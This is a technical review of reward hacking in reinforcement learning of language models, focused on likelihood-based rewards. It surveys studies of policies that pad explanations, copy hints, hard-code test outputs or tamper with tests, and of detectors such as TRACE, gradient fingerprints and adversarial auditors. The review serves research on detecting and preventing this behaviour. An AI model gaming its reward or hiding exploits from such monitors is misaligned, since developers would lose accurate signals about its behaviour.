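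The same three models judged with and without the rubric, so the reversal can't be due to weak judges. The reversal also makes the strong checker's HealthBench scores less reassuring, since about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also for including things. However, overall quality judged without the rubric fell less under the strong checker, by 0.95 points compared with 2.26 under the weak one.

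These checkers judge whether an answer meets a criterion, which a likelihood scorer never does, so neither the percentages nor the specific mistakes transfer to LongR. But GRPO reinforces high rewards whatever their source, so it should exploit a likelihood scorer's overestimates as readily as a checker's. The problem with the rubrics should also carry over. A more accurate model doesn't fix a rubric that mostly ignores factual errors, just as it doesn't fix a formula that ignores whether the answer depends on the quote.

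Researchers can test whether a larger checker is more accurate by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, and GPT-OSS-120B did better than GPT-4o-mini on that test. It is less certain that a larger likelihood scorer is more accurate on the text a trained policy writes. Larger language models usually predict ordinary text better, but the policy's text may differ from ordinary text. For instance, repeating a sentence raises its probability under both large and small models.

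### An older size trend

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of size much more systematically, with models from the GPT-3 era. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In their formula for the gold score, d(a − b log d), a stayed about the same across these sizes and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

distance at peak = exp(a/b − 1)

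gold score at peak = b exp(a/b − 1)

If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when d is 2.7. If a larger proxy lowers b to 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79, when d is 4.5. The larger proxy allows more training before the score starts to fall, but the formula has a peak for any positive b, so the score still declines eventually.

Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance, which suggests that a scorer's quality matters more than whether it is smaller than the policy. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold score and what people want, so the trend concerns only estimation error.

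### Retraining the scorer alongside the policy

The same formula predicts that retraining the proxy as the policy moves raises the final gold score. If training is split into k rounds of equal distance, each with a newly trained proxy, the score rises by b × d × log k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, four rounds would raise it from 1.23 to 4.00. This assumes that each new proxy is as reliable near the current policy as the first was near the original one. Retraining doesn't change a, which Gao and colleagues link to ordinary noise in the proxy.

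*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EAPO, a method for long documents that retrains the reward model. The policy quotes evidence before it reasons and answers. The reward model reads the evidence from all six responses to a question and grades each response's evidence from 1 to 5, so it is a checker and not a likelihood scorer. The grade, rescaled within the group of six, has a weight of 0.3 in the reward, compared with 0.6 for a correct answer.

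Every 20 steps, Guan and colleagues retrain the reward model on recent responses where its grade matched the outcome, meaning a high grade for a correct answer or a low grade for a wrong one. The table shows average scores on eight long-document tests.

| Policy | Before training | Format and outcome rewards | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 53.2 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.1 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
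| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 |

These gains combine the effects of grading evidence and retraining the grader. To separate them, Guan and colleagues also trained the last policy with a frozen reward model. On one test, this policy stopped improving after about step 50, while the one trained with the full method kept improving. Over 60 steps of the full method, the reward model's accuracy at picking the best of six sets of evidence rose from 69.0% to 74.0%. Retraining seems to help, but performance with the frozen model levelled off rather than collapsed. The frozen model may simply have become unable to distinguish between good pieces of evidence.

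The choice of retraining examples limits how well EAPO can correct exploitation. If the policy finds evidence that the reward model overrates and then answers wrongly, the high grade doesn't match the outcome, so the filter discards the example. If the policy recalls the answer from memory and copies a convincing quote, the grade and outcome match, and the reward model is trained to grade such quotes highly. Human annotators judged the evidence sufficient to support the answer in 97.3% of EAPO's responses, compared with 92.6% for the policy trained without evidence grades. Support did improve, but a policy answering from memory could pass the same test.

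Hong and colleagues use a more direct correction. At each step, a rule-based program picks a correct response, another model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the correct version higher. This prevented the collapse, and the policy reached 58.02. The reward model's test accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the frozen model's, so test accuracy could not be used to tell which reward model was safer to train against. But training the policy directly on the program's verdicts worked nearly as well, reaching 57.48. The method also needs such a program, which is often unavailable for the tasks where people use likelihood rewards.

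Correcting known exploits once may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling policy on a reward model of psychologists' preferences. The policy picked up patterns that the reward model scored highly, such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay". They then retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs of replies, in which the worse reply showed at least one of these patterns. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then declined on an outside benchmark while its reward kept rising, and most of its bad patterns were new. Retraining had raised the reward model's test accuracy only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The reward model was retrained only once, so this result doesn't rule out that continual updates like those in *Cooper* could work.

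### The case for a frozen scorer

Yu and colleagues object to EAPO because, they say, learned rewards are prone to instability and retraining them takes a lot of compute. The objection about compute looks overstated. Guan and colleagues report about 72 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 30-billion-parameter policy and about 2 GPU-hours for training the reward model. Even if each update took 2 GPU-hours, three updates would add less than a tenth to the 72. Yu and colleagues call their own reward, which is computed from a frozen model, a "white-box" measure. That term is also generous, because the formula is transparent but the probabilities in it come from a neural network.

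A good reason to freeze the scorer is that it then gives the same quote the same reward at step 10 and step 200, so changes in the reward reflect changes in the policy. If the scorer is updated along with the policy, the two can drift together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that adaptation alone may let them settle on a new and less visible form of hacking. But the policy can exploit any overestimate in a frozen scorer for the whole run.

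It isn't obvious what target to use when updating a likelihood scorer. EAPO can compare grades with outcomes, but no one can label a quote with its true probability. Training the scorer on the policy's own responses would make its probabilities more accurate for that text. But if the policy had begun to quote irrelevant boilerplate, the scorer would learn to expect boilerplate after a document and a question, and the reward for quoting it could rise.

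### What a better scorer can and cannot fix

A larger or updated scorer can reduce estimation error, such as overrating garbled text or needing an answer spelled out because it is bad at arithmetic. The rubric experiment suggests this could prevent a lot of exploitation. But such a scorer can't correct specification error. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, a larger checker that still tested only the last two digits would have accepted the same wrong answers. A larger scorer would also still reward a lucky guess, or a quote from a policy that could already answer correctly without it.

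With LongR, a larger scorer could make relevant and irrelevant quotes harder to tell apart. In the first made-up example, an ID code received a reward of 0.90 and a commonplace sentence 0.40, partly because the scorer predicted the sentence with limited confidence even when given the document. If a larger scorer copied both more confidently, reducing each loss to 0.1 with the document but leaving the losses without it unchanged, the rewards would be 0.98 and 0.90. The 32B scorer's benchmark results show no sign of harm from this, perhaps because GRPO can enlarge small differences in reward.

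## Testing a scorer before training against it

Before training, developers can look for a scorer's weaknesses by giving it texts of known quality and checking whether the better ones score higher. This takes far less compute than a training run. A scorer that gives bad texts higher scores in a simple test will probably do the same in training, but a scorer that passes may still fail on texts that nobody thought to include.

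### LongR's three tests

In the first of three tests of LongR's reward, Yu and colleagues checked whether evidence gets a higher reward just for being near the end of a document. They kept the query, the evidence and the background text the same, and moved the evidence sentence to about 5%, 50% or 95% of the way through. The average reward was 0.86, 0.86 and 0.85. This rules out a large average effect of position in these documents. The test doesn't show whether the reward can distinguish relevant quotes from irrelevant ones, because the quote was the right one every time.

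They then tested whether the reward favours rare text regardless of the query. They put two facts with random identifiers in the same document and asked about one or the other. The queried fact scored higher in every case, even after they swapped the positions of the two facts. Since the document and the quotes stayed the same when the query changed, only the query can explain why the ranking reversed.

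Part of the query's effect may come from wording it shares with the quote. If the query is for the access code of the Lisbon office, and the quote begins "The access code of the Lisbon office is", the query makes those words easier to predict even without the document. Scoring both quotes with the query alone would show how much of the difference between their scores comes from this shared wording.

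For the last test, Yu and colleagues inserted three irrelevant sentences into each document: one with a rare personal name, one with a numerical record and one with a fact specific to the document. The evidence scored higher than all three in every example, by an average of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40 respectively. They don't report how many examples they used, and the strength of a perfect result depends on that number. Twenty successes out of twenty are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, while a thousand out of a thousand would put it below about 0.3%.

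### When a correct ranking is enough

These margins measure how much higher the evidence scores than irrelevant text, but not how high irrelevant text scores. Yu and colleagues write in the main text that the reward for irrelevant content falls to near zero, but in the appendix they acknowledge that "irrelevant quotations receive positive rewards" and conclude that the useful signal is the margin. If the evidence in the last test scored 0.86, as it did in the position test, the irrelevant sentences scored about 0.46 to 0.61.

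Whether this matters depends on the choices open to the policy. If every response had to contain exactly one quote, a correct ranking would be enough to favour the evidence. Adding 0.5 to the reward of every quote would then cancel out under GRPO. But LongR's policy also chooses how many quotes to include, and whether to include any. With the estimates above, its options look like this:

| Quotes in the response | Contextual reward |
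|---|---|
| The evidence | 0.86 |
| The evidence and the irrelevant name | 0.74 |
| The irrelevant name | 0.61 |
| None | 0 |

The top three rows are in a sensible order, but the gap between the last two is a problem because a policy that has failed to find the evidence earns 0.61 by quoting something irrelevant. The outcome would be worse if LongR summed the rewards of its quotes instead of averaging them. The second row would then earn 1.47, and every further irrelevant sentence would add to the total.

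Averaging can also go wrong when a question needs two passages. Suppose one contains an identifier and scores 0.86, and the other is a plain sentence that scores 0.50. Quoting both gives an average of 0.68, but replacing the plain sentence with the irrelevant name raises it to 0.74. Yu and colleagues don't describe the wording of the evidence in their distractor test, so it is unclear whether they compared plain evidence with rare irrelevant text.

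A simple change would be to subtract the average reward of randomly chosen sentences from the same document. If that average were 0.5, the evidence would score 0.36, the irrelevant name 0.11, and a response with no quotes still 0. Responses with quotes would keep the same ranking, but the reward for merely quoting something would be much smaller. Yu and colleagues did not test this change. In their needle-in-a-haystack tests, the trained policy quoted no more distractors than one trained without the contextual reward, so the weakness may have had little effect in 200 steps.

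### Contexts with altered facts

*InfoMem* tests whether information gain can distinguish true evidence from false. The researchers took questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each passage twice, keeping its topic and style but changing the facts that the answer depends on. The scorer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then measured how much the original passage and each rewrite raised the likelihood of the correct answer.

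The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the true passage over all questions. On each question, a method gets 1 for ranking the true passage first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.977 |
| Strongest attention from the answer to the passage | 0.792 |
| Similarity of embeddings, three models | 0.714–0.727 |
| Total attention from the answer to the passage | 0.588 |
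| Random order | 0.611 |

Information gain must have ranked the true passage first about 95% to 97% of the time to reach 0.977. The other methods do badly because the altered passages share the original's subject and much of its wording.

However, the way the researchers selected questions made the test easier for information gain. They kept only questions that the scorer got wrong without the passage and right with it. This stops the scorer from relying on memory, but it also means the true passage was already known to help this scorer.

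The altered passages also don't test for an important kind of failure, in which a scorer rewards a passage that mentions the answer without supporting it. Because Gemini was instructed not to reveal the correct answer, a method that merely searched each passage for the answer might have done just as well. A harder test would include passages such as "Some tenants believe that the notice period is 60 days." Information gain might well fail that test, since it greatly overrated bare statements of the answer in the RORA experiments.

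### Seven flawed checkers and an exact one

Testing how a reward ranks whole responses is harder, because usually nobody knows exactly how good each response is. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, designed a task where a program can calculate exactly how good a response is. A model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data, and there are 124,416 possible requests.

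A program can try every combination to find each minimal set of features that settles the decision regardless of the other features' values. An exact checker compares these sets with the features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set. Recall is the share of a minimal set's features that the explanation cites, using the set for which that share is largest. The true reward is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

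One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, giving a true reward of 0.55. A checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision gave it a score of 1.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven flawed checkers and audited them on explanations that they had constructed for the purpose. For each sampled request, they wrote a faithful explanation, one with half the necessary features, one with every feature, one with only the decision, one with the wrong decision, and one with only irrelevant features. They measured two quantities:

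- Selection error is the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. Ties count as half an error, so guessing gives 0.5.
- The signed gap is the checker's average score minus the average true reward. A checker with a positive gap is optimistic.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each checker for 150 steps, while the exact checker recorded the true reward without influencing training. The true reward on test cases started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, each comes from a separate training run.

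| What the checker does | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision (sufficiency) | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
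| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

In one run with the sufficiency checker, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got slightly shorter in both runs, so a length limit would not have caught the padding.

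The checker that looked only at the decision failed for a different reason. Almost every response stated the right decision and got full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps all responses in the group had the same reward and the model learned nothing.

Checkers with a selection error below 0.1 did little or no harm, while those near 0.2 or above left the model worse than it started, though only slightly for the decision-only checker. But Arunkumar and colleagues ran this version of the audit after training, so these results did not test its predictions. They later repeated the training with different software and several model configurations. In all ten new comparisons, the sufficiency checker led to a lower true reward than the exact checker, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. They could not explain why the original gap was so much larger.

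They also conclude that optimistic checkers do more damage than pessimistic ones with the same selection error. This conclusion depends partly on an adjustment for steps in which the model learned nothing. Without that adjustment, the original runs show little difference, with losses of 0.204 and 0.232 for the sufficiency checker and 0.193 and 0.223 for the similarly inaccurate noisy checker. The repeat runs support the conclusion better, with losses of 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency checker and only 0.018 and 0.012 for the noisy one.

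Whether a scorer's scores are too high or too low also depends on the texts in the audit. The language-model judge scored the constructed explanations 0.067 too low on average, but it scored the model's own explanations at the start of training too high, giving 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. Despite this overestimate, training against the judge did no measurable harm, presumably because it still ranked explanations well.

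None of these checkers used likelihoods, but selection error would be easy to measure for a likelihood reward because it depends only on the order of the scores. Measuring the signed gap would need a true reward on the same scale, and information gain has no such counterpart. The audit should compare whole responses as well as single quotes. LongR's reward ranked every pair of quotes correctly in its own tests, but it would still give a higher score to a response with an irrelevant quote than to the same response without one.

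### What a fixed set of cases can miss

The audit exposed the sufficiency checker's weakness because Arunkumar and colleagues had thought to write padded explanations. Any fixed set of test cases is limited to texts that people thought of, while training searches for whatever scores highest. Adding random cases helps only a little with rare errors, like the single faulty passage among 10,000 in the earlier example.

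In a simulated task, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed set of hacks during training and varied the share of the policy's initial hacking that the set covered. The larger that share was, the less often the final policy hacked. But a developer who doesn't know all the exploits can't calculate the share.

Counting a checker's mistakes may not show how much harm they will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that also accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. With "python", the model wrote code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

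In one study, accuracy could collapse even if the checker had accepted very few wrong answers before training. In another comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on both sides of the correct one made more mistakes than a checker that accepted them on only one side, but did less damage. The damage depends on what a policy learns to do to trigger the mistake, which an error rate doesn't measure.

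### Searching for exploits

The next step is to search for bad texts that score well. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this for programs that check maths answers, code and requests to software tools. The search altered wrong responses, kept those that a deliberately faulty checker accepted and a stricter one rejected, and then altered those again. For maths, 51% of cases met both conditions at first, and 100% did after one more round. The stricter checkers accepted no wrong responses, but Ray cautions that this holds only for the cases the search generated.

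A tester could start looking for exploits in LongR's scorer by scoring every sentence of a document as a quote and reading the irrelevant sentences that get the highest rewards. This would cover all single-sentence quotes from that document, but not fragments, combinations of sentences or text that the policy makes up.

Training a second model to do the searching can find exploits that nobody would think to write. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes one search guided by the reward model's scores. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, pair the search with a detector. Their attacking model, the Hacker, trains against a frozen reward model that has learned from human preferences. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and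 estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

reward model's score + 0.5 × log A

so it does best with responses that score highly and also fool the Auditor. The Auditor learns from responses that people preferred and from Hacker responses with suspiciously high scores. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker close to ordinary text, so that it finds exploits a policy might actually write.

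Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | Good responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's activations therefore contained information about exploitation that was missing from its score. Beigi and colleagues used this information in training by multiplying each reward by a power of the Auditor's score, A. With A squared, a response with the average A for good responses keeps 79% of its reward, and one with the average A for exploits keeps 4%.

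On coding tasks, where a model can cheat by tampering with the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs, Llama-3.1-8B cheated 3.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 56.9% after ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits reduced the rate to 32.3%, and using the Auditor reduced it to 18.4%. Both rates are still far higher than before training, so searching for exploits did not produce a complete defence.

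The Auditor also detected the kinds of exploit it had trained on much better than other kinds. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it rated a good response above an exploit, where guessing would give 0.5. An Auditor trained on coding exploits scored 0.84 on new coding exploits. One trained on coding exploits and tested on flattery or excessive length, or the other way round, scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

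Beigi and colleagues tested only learned reward models, but the method could also work for a likelihood scorer such as Qwen3-4B, because developers who run the model themselves can read its activations. The developers would still need a way to decide which high-scoring texts are bad. For LongR, people could label a sample of quotes as relevant or irrelevant.

No such detector could show whether LongR's policy relied on a quote, because the scorer's input includes neither the policy's reasoning nor its answer. Checking for that reliance requires testing the policy itself, for example by editing the document.

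## Detecting exploitation during and after training

A rising reward can mean either improvement or exploitation. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone may not be enough to tell which, so detection needs outside information, such as another model's score or the answer the policy gives when its reasoning is cut short.

Researchers have tested only one of the methods below, a check for overly broad questions in a system called InfoPO, on a likelihood reward. They tested the others on code, maths, logic puzzles, games or grades from judge models, so most would need changes to work with a likelihood scorer.

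### Scores from models outside training

The simplest check is to run a second scorer, one not used in training, on the policy's outputs. If the training scorer's reward keeps rising while the second scorer's levels off, the policy may be exploiting the training scorer's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three models this way. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it, which is cautious because one lenient model is enough to clear a bad answer.

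They also compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, about 3,200 in each field. On a 100-point accuracy measure, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training checker scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the panel members were hardly more accurate than the checker they were meant to audit. The weak checker scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

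On a different set of answers, each panel member agreed with the other two members' majority on 95% to 97% of criteria. One would expect this pattern if the models shared some errors, although the measures differ and experts often disagree among themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out shared errors.

Scorers that learn from the same material are likely to share errors. For example, two models trained on similar web text will both have seen few badly scanned tables and may misjudge them in the same way. Some models also learn from other models' judgments, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a reward built this way inherits the supervising model's blind spots.

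Comparing two scorers reveals less exploitation when their errors are correlated. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, equal spread and correlation ρ. If the policy finds text that the training scorer overrates by 3 nats, the second scorer will overrate it by 3ρ nats on average. The average gap between the scores is then 3 nats if the errors are independent, but only 0.6 if ρ is 0.8.

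A second check of the same kind as the first may add little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or editing the test files. Adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally, but a language model that judged the solutions was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases.

For LongR, the second scorer should come from a different model family. Different families split text into different tokens, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. Relative information gain avoids this problem because it is a ratio of two losses over the same tokens, so the token count cancels. The two scorers may still differ in their typical scores, so the useful comparison is between the changes in each score since training began.

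A second likelihood scorer can reveal only estimation error, so at least one held-out measure should be something other than a likelihood, such as human ratings of whether each quote is relevant.

### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a diagnostic that needs no second model. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions, and had the policy score those responses with and without the rubric. The self-internalisation gap is the average of

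log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in its context. If their average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric.

In each of the four main training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak checkers, the gap stopped closing partway through training, although the checkers' own rewards kept rising until the end or close to it. The gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same step for medical policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For a medical policy with 32 billion parameters, they peaked 75 steps apart.

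In those three runs, stopping at the gap's best value would have left the panel reward at most 0.13% below its highest value, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the highest training reward. The gap was the better guide to when to stop, but the benefit was small.

The gap could also close for bad reasons, since a policy that wrote the same repetitive text with and without the rubric would have a gap of zero. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the weak-checker runs by having the panel grade the responses written with the rubric, and the quality of those responses stayed high throughout. Longer answers don't explain the closing gap either, because answers grew most under the weak checkers, where the gap stopped closing.

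But the diagnostic relies on the rubric to describe good answers. Under the strong medical checker, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots, describes the general problem that signals a model computes about itself are easy to obtain but only indirectly related to how well it does the task.

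LongR has no rubric, but developers could mark the relevant evidence for a few hundred validation questions. They would sample responses with the evidence marked, then measure the probability the policy assigns to those responses without the marks. Once a response has copied the first few words of a sentence, the rest is nearly certain to follow, so the measurement should focus on those first words.

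### Evaluator stress tests

A good scorer should react to changes in content and largely ignore changes in presentation. Akter, Shihab and Sharma, in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make controlled edits to separate the two kinds of sensitivity, and check that the edits have the intended effect on meaning. One way to summarise the result is

format sensitivity / (content sensitivity + a small constant)

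where each sensitivity is the average change in score after that kind of edit. A high ratio suggests that an output owes its score to its presentation.

Experts labelled 2,156 episodes of reinforcement learning for the evaluation. About one in five of the test's flags was false (78.4% precision), and the test missed nearly one case in five (81.7% recall). Akter and colleagues also applied the test to four language-model tasks.

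The source of the result is unclear, however. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same precision and recall, also on 2,156 labelled episodes. It attributes them to six detectors for signs such as sudden jumps in reward. Some of these detectors also need the true reward, which developers who use a likelihood reward rarely have.

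If a tester changes the punctuation in a quote but not in the document, the quote is no longer an exact copy, so its loss under a likelihood scorer rises even if the policy chose it well. The tester should make the same formatting change in both places. To test content, the tester could replace the quote with another sentence from the document that has a similar length and style but doesn't help answer the question.

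Suppose a relevant quote scores 0.86. If reformatting it changes the score by 0.04 and replacing it with irrelevant text lowers the score by 0.30, the ratio of the first change to the second is about 0.13. If the changes are 0.20 and 0.05, the ratio is 4. The test would still miss a scorer that responds to the wrong content. LongR's scorer might give a higher score to a rare name than to a plain but relevant fact, and the test would count that as sensitivity to content.

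### How early the policy can earn the reward

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. TRACE cuts off the policy's reasoning at several points, forces an immediate answer each time, and records the average proxy reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

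| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Policy copies a hint | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the policy before training.

Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks. For example, some maths prompts contained a hint that gave the right answer disguised as a problem number, and one checker accepted any negative number. They labelled hacking in the tasks with hints by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the policy then failed. They measured detection by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

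For a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on hinted maths problems, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating reached about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader scored less than 0.1. The readers did badly because the policy often copied an answer and wrote a plausible solution around it. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the maths problems contained hints.

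A policy can also have the answer early without exploiting anything, since it may keep writing after it has solved an easy problem, or the question may be multiple-choice and easy to guess. TRACE can't assess a policy that skips reasoning, as one small coding model did. If the untrained policy already exploits hints, the threshold will be too high. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach a policy to hide the exploit until the end of its reasoning, though they did not test this.

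TRACE would be easy to adapt to rewards that score a reference answer. The scorer can compute that answer's probability each time the reasoning is cut short, without sampling any answers. A high score could then indicate an early guess or a question that is easy for the scorer.

LongR's contextual reward is less suitable because it is 0 until the policy quotes something. A tester could instead make the policy answer before its first quote and check whether the answer is correct. But the document is already in the prompt, so the policy may have found the answer there without quoting it. Repeating the test without the document would show how often the policy can answer correctly from memory.

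### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compare responses by how training on each one would change the policy. For each response, they compute the gradient of its loss with respect to a small set of added weights in five layers. They then compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to length 1 to produce the response's fingerprint.

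A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups, but it can't determine which group contains the hacking. Someone therefore reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and labels the groups. In the experiments, a strong language model did the reading and labelling.

On logic puzzles, the fingerprint method reached an F1 of around 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a model reading the reasoning. On code, the figures were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The comparison somewhat favours fingerprints, since the other two methods had no labelled examples.

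The researchers also used each detector to filter training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled responses with correct final answers, and fine-tuned the policy on those that the detector classified as legitimate. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the policy solved after fine-tuning. In maths and code, a solution counted only if the policy didn't depend on the hint.

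| Training data | Maths | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| TRACE selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fingerprint selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

Selecting by fingerprint worked best on all three tasks, but did not fully undo the damage. Training without hints gave scores of 48.4 in maths and 36.5 in code.

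Detection got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of more equal size. It also produces two groups when there is no hacking, and those groups might differ only in topic or difficulty.

The fingerprint calculation doesn't use the reward, so it would be the same for LongR, although long documents would make it compute-intensive. Labelling would be harder, because a reader can't tell from a response whether the policy relied on its quote. The labels would have to come from document-editing tests.

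### Whether the policy can describe the exploit

A policy may learn its scorer's flaws before it exploits them often. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looked for this knowledge in models trained to write code. The training tests had three known loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

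At regular intervals, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of programs that passed the faulty tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the policy whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The early-warning score was the share of programs for which all three replies earned at least 4.

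In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter policy, this score passed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, meaning a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40-step lead may not hold elsewhere.

The score also helped predict later hacking by policies that still rarely hacked. Among policies with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 37% for those with high scores and 5% for those with low scores. Asking the policy directly was important because about a third of what it knew about how exploits worked did not appear in its ordinary reasoning.

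A high early-warning score shows that a policy can recognise an exploit, but not that the policy uses it. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the policy to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. The policy had already been hacking before the switch, which makes this quick return less surprising.

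The researchers also found the same knowledge in the policy's activations, slightly earlier than in its replies. Removing the relevant directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy on a separate test. But it also made the policy fail the faulty tests more often, so Beigi and colleagues don't consider it a clean fix.

A version for LongR could show the policy a question, a document and two quotes, one plain but relevant and the other irrelevant but full of rare details. The tester would ask the policy which quote supports the answer and which one the scorer would rate higher. Growing accuracy on both questions would be a warning sign. The test would miss a policy that learned to prefer high-scoring quotes without being able to explain why.

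### A check for one suspected exploit

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a likelihood reward to train agents that ask users for missing details. After the agent asks a question and receives a reply, the policy computes the average log-probability of the tokens in its own next action. It then repeats the calculation with "No information found." in place of the reply. The reward for asking the question is the difference between the two averages.

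The policy could exploit this reward with a broad question such as "How can I help you today?", which may draw a long reply that changes what the agent does next without supplying the missing detail. A better scorer would not fix this, because the policy's probabilities for its own actions are already exact.

Kong and colleagues therefore labelled each question as targeted if it asked for a specific detail, such as an order number, and generic otherwise. They examined the turns with the highest information gain, and compared the full method with a version without its gate. The gate gives information gain less weight when the outcome rewards in a group differ widely, so information gain has the most influence when outcomes provide little signal.

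| | Full method | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average gain, targeted questions | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average gain, generic questions | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between gain and response length | 0.157 | 0.352 |
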